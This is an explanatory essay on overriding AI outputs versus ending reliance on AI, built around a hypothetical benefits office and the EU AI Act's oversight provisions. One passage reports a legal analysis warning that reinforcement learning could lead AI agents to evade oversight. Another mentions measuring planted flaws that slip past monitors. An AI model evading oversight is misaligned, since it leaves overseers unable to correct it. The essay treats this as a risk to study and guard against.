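# Overriding an AI Output and Ending Reliance on AI

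## What it means to override an AI output and to stop relying on AI

Organisations use AI systems for work that people used to do, such as scoring loan applications, reading medical scans and deciding claims for public money. Anyone who wants to keep control of such work has to distinguish the power to override from the power to exit. To override is to disregard, change or reverse a single output of the system, meaning one score, recommendation, decision or action. To exit is to stop relying on AI for a function while still performing that function acceptably. One person can override an output in a few seconds, but an exit takes an organisation, sometimes a whole society, and can take years.

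A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the difference between overriding an AI output and ending reliance on AI. Before the office used AI, its 200 caseworkers each decided 10 claims a day, for a total of 2,000. Now an AI system decides 3,000 claims a day, and 40 staff review its decisions. Any of the 40 can read the file on a claim the system has refused and grant the claim. But if the system disappeared, the same 40 people, working at the old caseworkers' pace, would decide only 400 claims a day, and the other 2,600 would wait.

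### The two powers

An organisation has the power to override when an authorised person can replace one output before its effects become final. In a benefits office, for example, a reviewer is authorised if the payment system acts on their change; a trainee who can only attach a comment to the file has no override. The reviewer must also be able to reach their own decision, which takes access to the file and a working knowledge of the rules. If a refusal will stop a claimant's rent payment at the end of the month, a reviewer who grants the claim on the 20th has overridden the refusal. Granting it two months later, after the landlord has evicted the claimant, is too late, because paying the arrears does not return the flat. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires roughly this kind of power over high-risk AI systems, the category that faces the Act's strictest requirements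 short of a ban.

An organisation has the power to exit when it can perform the function without AI at a stated volume and quality, within a stated time and cost, and can keep doing so. Without those figures, the claim means little, because almost any office can decide some claims by hand. The last condition rules out a fortnight of overtime after which the backlog returns. An exit requires a fallback, which is a way of doing the work without AI, including the necessary staff, skills, records and procedures. The benefits office still has part of one in its 40 reviewers, and rebuilding the rest would take money and time.

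Reliance is the use of AI to perform a function. Dependence is reliance that the organisation cannot end at acceptable cost and within an acceptable time. When the AI system decided its first claim, the office relied on it but did not depend on it, because the office still had 200 caseworkers. People will disagree about whether the office depends on the system today because they differ on what is acceptable. For example, a finance ministry might accept a year's delay, while a claimant with no savings might accept only a week's.

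Dependence in this sense can be a reasonable choice, and few people would want to keep every function ready for a return to manual work. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a study of how working with AI changes people, proposes the term "governable dependence" for dependence that people can observe, that suits the role, and that leaves them the capacities the role still requires. The paper uses "dependence" more loosely, to mean something closer to an individual's repeated use of AI, and it doesn't specify which capacities people should keep. But it also warns that a person can remain formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to contest a decision or recover from a failure changes, and this applies to the benefits office too.

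An organisation can depend on an AI system regardless of the system's quality. Shelby (2026) writes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a British financial firm can run a system that is accurate, fair, documented and overseen, and still have no rehearsed way to keep the service going if the model's only supplier fails or changes the model. Shelby asks both whether the system is fit to rely on and whether the service survives when it is not. An override helps mainly with the first question.

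### From one output to a whole society

Several other powers lie between overriding one decision and doing without AI altogether. The table orders them by how much of the arrangement each one changes.

| Step | Who holds the power | What must exist | Reliance on AI afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override one output | An authorised reviewer | The file, knowledge of the rules, time before the decision takes effect | Continues |
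| Halt the system | The manager in charge; sometimes the supplier, a court or a regulator | A way to stop every running copy, and a plan for the work that piles up | Stops, and the work may stop too |
| Switch supplier | The organisation's head, within its contracts | A second supplier, data in a form that can move, staff who can run the new system | Continues with another system |
| Exit for one function | The head of that function, with a budget | A fallback for that function at the stated volume and quality | Ends for that function |
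| Exit across an organisation | Its board, or the ministry above it | Fallbacks for all its functions that can run at the same time | Ends in that organisation |
| Exit across a sector or society | No single body: legislators, regulators and many organisations together | Enough skilled people, records and training places for everyone at once | Ends, or shrinks to uses that society can drop |

To halt a system is to stop it running, whether or not anything takes over its work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, such as when a model runs on known machines that someone can disconnect. Their concern is that stopping one component may not stop the process it belongs to. Suppose the benefits office sends each refusal automatically to a debt-recovery program and to the city's housing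 department. Halting the claims system prevents new refusals, but the program and the department continue to act on the old ones. An organisation may also have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but be unable to do without it, because it has no workable alternative. If the benefits office manager switched off the claims system, the office would have 2,600 undecided claims by evening, even with all 40 reviewers deciding claims by hand.

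A supplier switch replaces one AI system or vendor with another. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on who controls the AI that states and institutions use, lists what leaving a cloud provider may involve for an essential service: rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the services that check identities and monitor performance, rebuilding whatever the organisation had adapted from the old model, and retraining staff. After the switch, the benefits office would still decide its claims by AI. The new system might also have the fault that made the office leave, since a few firms supply the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) and two rival claims systems may run on the same one. Shelby points out that a sector can come to share such a dependency without any single firm being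 able to see it.

An office's ability to switch AI suppliers is separate from its ability to stop relying on AI, so switching is not a partial step toward stopping. An office with no caseworkers can't stop, even if five vendors are willing to supply it. If an office has kept all its caseworkers, it can stop even when it has no other supplier to switch to because it uses the only claims software on the market.

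Exit for a single function is the first step at which people take the work back. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams in which people and AI agents share tasks, makes this a rule of daily management. Whenever a team delegates a task to AI, it must be able to return the task to people "without friction or stigma", and it must keep a register of what it has delegated and why. Its reason is that organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more, so taking a task back needs to be routine. The rule assumes there are people who can do the task, but the benefits office has 40 and would need 300 at the old pace.

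Tran's review distinguishes two things that phrases like "human control" tend to conflate. Authoritative corrigibility means that evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction. Retained option value means that an alternative remains technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. An institution can have the first without the second. These concepts don't exactly match overriding an output and ending reliance on AI, because a body that orders changes to a whole system does more than override one output, and a second AI supplier would count as a feasible alternative even though reliance on AI would continue.

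Ending reliance on AI across a whole organisation is harder than ending each use separately, because the fallback plans may depend on the same staff. Suppose the benefits office also uses AI to check for fraud. Its fallback plan for claims borrows the fraud investigators, and its fallback plan for fraud borrows the claims reviewers, so either plan works alone but the office can't carry out both at once. The same problem occurs across a sector. If every benefits office in the country stopped using AI at the same time, they would all be trying to hire the same former caseworkers in the same month, and no manager has the authority to decide which office gets them.

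### Cost, time and what comes back

It is useful to know how much reversing a decision to adopt a technology would cost, how long it would take and what it would restore. People often ask only whether the decision is reversible, but a yes or no tells them little, because a rich country with enough money and several decades could probably rebuild almost any administrative function without AI.

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the first two tend to grow. Early in a technology's life people can change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996),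 was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that the pollution is easy to see, cars are hard to change.

Entrenchment causes the second half of the dilemma. Other technologies and arrangements develop around an established one, until changing it means changing them too. Suppose the ministry, pleased with the benefits office's new speed, promises every claimant an answer within two days, and landlords and food banks begin to plan around that. Returning to caseworkers would break the promise and disrupt those plans, even though nobody decided to make the AI system permanent. Genus and Stirling highlight other obstacles that Collingridge identified, including competition, which leads rivals to race to develop the established technology rather than look for an alternative, and scale, because mistakes in large,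 capital-intensive systems with long lead times are slow and expensive to correct.

Collingridge's vocabulary also applies to the two powers. He calls a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply and correct it at little expense. Genus and Stirling read him as separating this from controllability, which is how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can change the direction of a technology. Croy, however, quotes a passage in which Collingridge treats easy correction, easy control and keeping options open as "three equivalent ways" of looking at the same art. The two readings are compatible once it is clear which decision someone wants to correct. A reviewer at the benefits office can correct the refusal of one claim in minutes, but correcting the decision to hand all claims to an AI system takes 260 more people. Attentive reviewers therefore make individual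 refusals highly corrigible without making the handover any easier to reverse.

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge acknowledged, and that Collingridge gives no way to tell how much of it to buy. If nobody can predict a new technology's harms, nobody can say whether they will be bad enough to justify the expense of staying flexible, and mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy would settle for having some easily corrected options among those under development. The objection has more force against a general rule that every technology must stay easy to reverse than against an office that is replacing its own caseworkers, because that office knows what they cost, how many claims they decided and how often appeals overturned them. The office can work out the cost of a fallback but cannot estimate well the chance of needing one, so the argument is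 mostly about how large a fallback to pay for.

The philosopher Jan Peter Bergen asked in 2016 whether burying radioactive waste deep underground is a reversible technology. He counts a technology as fully reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment in a society and can undo its undesirable outcomes if they wish. To test the first condition, he asks whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to an alternative if problems arose. Whether a switch is reasonable depends partly on its cost and the time it takes. The result also depends on how the technology is defined. Switching suppliers passes the test if the technology is one vendor's claims system, but if it is the use of AI to decide claims, passing requires an end to that use.

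Bergen uses an account from economics to explain how the first ability is gradually lost. Each past decision creates a small irreversibility, meaning a cost to undo it, and these costs interlock, so undoing one decision means undoing others. With buried waste, the ability to reverse course shrinks as the work proceeds and effectively ends when engineers seal the site. Bergen discusses the criticism that the reasons for reversing course, such as better technology or a site that performs worse than expected, are likely to become stronger over time, while the ability to do so shrinks.

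People can stop a practice without undoing its effects, or undo its effects without stopping. In the United States, orders for new nuclear plants had stopped by the end of the 1970s, but existing plants kept running and producing waste. The benefits office could put caseworkers back on new claims and do nothing for the people the AI system had wrongly refused. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping the source may leave earlier consequences intact. The office could also trace those people, decide their claims again, pay what it owed them, and keep using AI. Stopping and undoing both require records of which decisions the system made and on what information.

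A ministry that stops relying on AI also has to decide whether to restore its old office or build one that can handle current demand. The old office's 200 caseworkers decided 2,000 claims a day. If 3,000 now arrive, rebuilding that office exactly would leave 1,000 claims a day undecided.

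## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, the benefits office's claims system would count as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14, the rule on human oversight, would therefore cover it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's five paragraphs as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force that day. It postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording.

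### Who builds in oversight and who carries it out

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Under the Act's definitions, a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the ministry wrote its own claims software, it would be both. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces these definitions.

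The Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, so Article 14 describes a property the product must have when the provider supplies it, much as a saw must have a guard. A provider can design a screen that shows a reviewer why the system refused a claim, but it cannot control how many caseworkers the office using the system employs.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when someone uses the system as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way. The paragraph doesn't list specific risks, so a lawyer could argue that dependence is one of them. For example, an office that uses the system may let its caseworkers go, and claimants then suffer when the system fails. But that harm comes from the system being unavailable, and the rest of the article only provides for people watching a system at work.

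Under paragraph 3, a provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could tell deployers to keep enough trained caseworkers to take over the work, and deployers would have to comply because Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use. But Article 14 does not require providers to give this instruction, and they have little commercial reason to tell customers to stay ready to work without their product.

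### The five abilities

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
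- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make it possible for human overseers to override an output or decide not to use the system. It doesn't require overseers to override any particular share of outputs.

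Point (d) allows a reviewer to keep a claim away from the system. For example, a reviewer might decide a claim by hand because the claimant has income from three countries and the system can't read the foreign documents. The other verbs apply once an output exists. The Act doesn't define them, but in their ordinary senses, a reviewer disregards a recommendation by not acting on it, overrides a decision by replacing it, and reverses a decision by undoing it after it has taken effect.

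The phrase "in any particular situation" means the power applies to one case at a time. Because "any" is broad, a reviewer could decline to use the system in one situation after another until nobody was using it, and Article 14 doesn't forbid this. But the provider has met point (d) once the software lets a reviewer take a claim back from the system, even if nobody has time to decide it. According to the non-binding summary at the top of the Commission's page, humans must be able to "override the system", but the binding text refers only to overriding its output.

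AI agents make reversal harder. An agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps using outside tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists sending emails, processing refunds and modifying databases among the things agents do, often without a person approving each step. Nobody can unsend an email telling a claimant that her payments have ended, and a claimant may spend a mistaken payment before anyone notices the error. A person's power to decide on such actions is useful only before the agent takes them, for example if the agent waits for confirmation before any step that nobody can undo.

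Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard applying Article 14 to such agents must address the oversight gap created by their autonomy. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some behaviour, could lead agents to evade oversight. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a legal analysis, not a test of agents. A provider could address the concern about irreversible steps by requiring confirmation, but the office would still rely on the agent for all other work.

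Point (e) is about halting the system in a "safe state", which refers to the condition of the system and not of the service it supports. Annex III also covers systems that rank emergency calls by urgency. Such a system might halt safely by finishing the call it is ranking and passing later calls on unranked, so that no call is lost. The dispatchers would then have to rank the calls themselves. Whether they could keep up would depend on how many were on shift and how recently they had practised, neither of which is part of the system's design.

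Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. An ordinary high-risk output can take effect unless someone intervenes, but a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. If each of two officers wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. If the second officer has already seen the first one's verdict, the mistakes probably aren't independent. The rule exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Authorities have the most obvious use for the technology in these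 fields. Even where the rule applies, a force that checks every match may still have no other way to find a face in a crowd.

### The provisions closest to exit

Other articles of the Act come closer to addressing how to end reliance on AI because they concern the deployer's staff, its plans for when things go wrong, or the removal of a system from use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties, including the duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The benefits office must therefore keep some people who understand the system and can overrule it. Article 26 doesn't set a number, however, and its third paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The office could comply with its 40 reviewers and no other caseworkers.

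Article 4, on AI literacy, doesn't ensure that staff can do the work without AI. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Even someone who knows a great deal about AI may be unable to decide a claim from a paper file.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of Article 79. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, without undue delay. The duty to suspend applies whether or not the deployer has another way to do the work.

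This gives an office without a fallback a reason not to look for problems. If its manager concludes that the system may be harming people, the office must suspend it, and 2,600 claims a day go undecided. A manager who has kept the caseworkers can act on a weaker suspicion because suspending the system disrupts less work. Being able to work without the system would therefore make the suspension duty more effective, but the article doesn't require it.

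Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An office that kept them for only six months would struggle to trace someone it had wrongly refused a year earlier. The logs also cannot replace a manual for deciding claims, because they only record how the system operated.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Article 27 exempts the systems in point 2 of Annex III,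 which are safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity, where an interruption could harm many people within hours.

The assessment must describe, among other things, how long and how often the deployer intends to use the system, which groups it might harm and how, how human oversight will work, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. A fallback would naturally go under the last item. The benefits office could write that, if it suspends the system, 60 trained staff from other departments will decide the most urgent claims by hand. It could instead comply by describing a complaints procedure and a line of responsibility, since the article mentions governance arrangements and complaint mechanisms but not continued service.

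Deployers must update the assessment when one of the listed elements changes, but the number of staff who could do the work without AI isn't listed. The office could therefore let its last caseworker go without revising the assessment, unless it had described its caseworkers there.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must develop a questionnaire for these assessments, and deployers must submit the completed form to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus now lets them refer to sections of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the material. If the questionnaire included a question about how the deployer would continue its work after suspending the system, each of these deployers would have to think at least once about how to work without it. A written answer would still be weaker evidence that a deployer could do so than a day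 of working without the system.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mentions backup plans. Under paragraph 4, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Both the redundancy solutions and the backup plans are therefore optional.

The redundancy is also technical, so a provider could keep a second copy of the model on another server or switch to a simpler model when the main one fails, and the office would still rely on AI. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, which earlier scholars had largely neglected. A stricter Article 15 would probably produce more reliable systems, which could make an office more willing to lay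 off its caseworkers.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must also inform deployers where applicable. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it doesn't affect a copy that the benefits office already uses. A recall does affect that copy, because it means returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the claims system runs on the provider's servers, the provider could disable it in an afternoon.

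Article 79 allows market surveillance authorities to require corrective action, withdrawal or recall when a system presents a risk. For some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus gives enforcement to the AI Office instead. Before the AI Office withdraws or recalls a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority. Articles 20 and 79 give deployers a good reason to prepare to work without a system, because a provider or regulator could take it away at short notice even if the deployer was satisfied with it. Neither article requires deployers to be able to work without the system.

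Other laws may impose the missing duty. Article 26 does not affect deployers' other obligations under EU or national law. Financial firms, for example, already face rules on planning an exit from certain suppliers.

### The comparison with data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also applies to individual decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

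Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is about what the overseer can do. Article 22 stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision, but Article 14 also covers high-risk systems that only make recommendations. Both can apply to the same system. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 alongside the high-risk rules for AI agents that screen job applicants.

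Article 22 can affect staffing more than Article 14 does. If none of the exceptions applied to the benefits office, a person would have to take a real part in all 3,000 decisions a day. Each of the 40 reviewers would handle 75 claims, which leaves about six minutes per claim in an eight-hour day, compared with the 48 minutes the old caseworkers had. The office might hire more reviewers, which would help if it later stopped relying on the AI. But reviewers who can check a recommendation in six minutes can't necessarily investigate and decide a claim without one.

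### When the rules apply

Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not yet apply. They would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union adopted the Omnibus in July and postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates now depend on the kind of system and when it first reached the market.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
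| --- | --- |
| New system for a use listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is, or is a safety component of, a product under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before its date and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
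| Any other system already on the market before its date | Only if its design changes significantly |
| AI in machinery | Through machinery law, with equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

The exemption for existing systems covers every unit of a type and model, not only those already sold. A bank could start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without coming under Article 14 if the first unit of that model went on sale before December 2027 and the design hadn't changed. The benefits office, as a public authority, would have to comply by August 2030. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product-safety law gives equivalent protection, and it may limit how several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, apply there.

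### How anyone would check compliance

A provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a working draft and had not entered public enquiry, when outsiders can comment on it. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, aimed to complete the set of standards in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. Because the working text is confidential, Nannini and colleagues describe only its scope and infer from the Act what it will have to contain.

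Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall between a checklist and an experiment. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseers about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an office could pass even if its reviewers approved every output. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode decisions accurately.

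An experiment gives better evidence about oversight, but it needs specialists, costs more and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also note that some requirements have no agreed measure. Experts define fairness in several ways that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so a tester can't simply count the unfair outputs that a reviewer missed. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

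Both kinds of test examine people who are overseeing a running system. To find out whether the benefits office could stop relying on its claims system, an auditor would have to switch the system off for several weeks, count the claims staff decided by hand, and check a sample of those decisions against the rules. The office would need another source for the 2,600 missing decisions a day during the test, and this difficulty alone might persuade a ministry to settle for the checklist.

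## When an override changes the outcome

A reviewer at the benefits office can have every ability that Article 14 lists and still make no difference to a claimant. An override changes what happens to her only if:

- there is still time before the effect is final;
- the reviewer has the information to judge the output;
- the reviewer is competent to judge it;
- the reviewer can overrule it without penalty;
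- someone can supply a decision to put in its place.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) contains a similar list of four conditions, one of which is "fitting intentions", meaning the overseer wants to reduce the risk. That condition falls under authority in the list above, because an employer's rewards and penalties strongly influence what reviewers want.

### How each condition fails

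An override changes the outcome only if it comes before the AI's mistake becomes final. A car's mistake becomes final within seconds, so an override works only if the person is already watching. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the safety driver responsible for overseeing it was watching a television show on her phone. A refusal of benefits may leave weeks for an override, provided the office doesn't stop the payments first.

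**Information.** In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using travel records to find people claiming child benefit from abroad. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC had stopped checking those records against claimants' tax data. Anyone reviewing a case from the travel record alone could see that a mother had booked a flight out, but not that she had missed it and gone to work on Monday. HMRC was matching databases, not using AI, but someone reviewing an AI output from the same records would have the same problem.

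A judge needs to know what a score measures to have grounds for rejecting it. The Basque Country's justice system uses a scoring tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Its designers built it for police officers, but judges later began using it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes reports that both groups often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

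*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career when an organisation measures throughput. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for volume. At the benefits office, a manager could discourage overrides without forbidding them by ranking reviewers on claims closed per day. A reviewer who spends 48 minutes deciding one claim afresh could have done more than nine quick checks in that time.

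Overriding an AI's refusal of a claim doesn't get the claimant's rent paid, because somebody still has to decide the claim. When the automated systems on Air France Flight 447 failed in 2009, the pilots had control of the aircraft but couldn't fly it adequately by hand, partly because they had relied on systems they did not understand well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection from handover, in which people take over when a system fails or reaches its limits. Overriding a refusal usually takes both, since the reviewer has to notice the error and then decide the claim.

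### What 40 reviewers can check in a day

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office spends five minutes on each case. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can check 96 cases and 40 reviewers can check 3,840. The system decides only 3,000 a day, so the office seems to have enough staff.

The 3,000 checks use 250 of the 320 working hours, leaving 70 hours in total for the cases where a reviewer disagrees with the system. The previous caseworkers took 48 minutes a claim, so 70 hours is enough for about 87 fresh decisions, or just under 3% of the day's claims. Some overrides are much quicker, such as correcting a monthly income of 900 that the system read as 9,000. But if the checks turn up more than 87 claims that need a full decision, the office must pay for overtime, let a backlog grow or have reviewers disagree less often, and the last of these costs it nothing.

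In five minutes, a reviewer can compare the output with the file. That will catch a misread payslip, a missing document, a date outside the claim period or a reason that contradicts the evidence. It won't catch an unrecorded source of income, a forged letter from a landlord or an exception that depends on something nobody asked the claimant. Caseworkers could use their 48 minutes to phone the claimant and ask. If the file is tidy and the reason for refusal is plausible, a reviewer who only compares the two can't tell whether the refusal is wrong.

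Reviewers may miss errors without realising it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A benefits reviewer makes the same kind of check by confirming that every box on a form is filled in.

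A short review can still be good if software directs the reviewer to the right evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection lawsuits met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. When an AI assistant gave them citations, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt. Documents can settle these questions, though, so the assistant might not help a reviewer discover a fact that is missing from the file.

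### What reviewers do when the output is wrong

Researchers have measured automation bias most clearly in medicine, where they can compare a clinician's answer with a known result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

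More recent experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so the advice left them with nine more wrong answers than before.

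*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so experts must have accepted more than 7% of the bad advice. Time pressure didn't change how often they accepted bad advice, but it seemed to make their errors larger. The paper offers only descriptive statistics on this because filtering had shrunk the sample.

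In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). At these rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy if the AI was right on more than about a quarter of the images. A hospital's average results could therefore improve while its staff did worse on the cases where they needed to override the AI.

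Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight outside medicine in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They measured the effort and trustworthiness of 500 people in a laboratory and used the results to train two recommendation systems, a generic one optimised for accuracy and one designed to be fair with respect to gender and nationality. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, with or without a recommendation.

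The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. The generic system favoured men and Germans, and its advice biased the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The choices were made in an experiment, so nobody's job or loan depended on them. The professionals also criticised the selection of candidate characteristics.

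### How to read an override rate

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. An external audit of VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The system may usually have been right, or the officers may have been deferring to it. We can't tell which from the rate alone, as two versions of the benefits office illustrate. For simplicity, every override in the table corrects a real error.

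| | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Weak system, deferring reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions a day | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions by the system | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers override | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 0 | 240 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 30 | 30 | 6 |

The last row shows how to tell the two offices apart. A supervisor mixes 30 deliberately wrong refusals into the day's work, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the missed ones before they reach a claimant. In the second office the reviewers catch 20%, which suggests that their 60 genuine overrides also caught about 20% of the real errors, so there would be about 300 real errors in all. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners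 what they missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related measure for AI agents, the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are like the real ones. If the supervisor plants misspelled names but the real errors are missed exceptions to the rules, the reviewers will look far better at catching errors than they are.

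An office can also ask a person to decide the case before seeing the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes for better and for worse. At the benefits office, deciding 30 randomly chosen claims this way each day would take 24 hours of work, a full day for three reviewers. If the caseworkers phoned the claimants, these decisions, unlike planted errors, could also expose mistakes that a five-minute check would miss.

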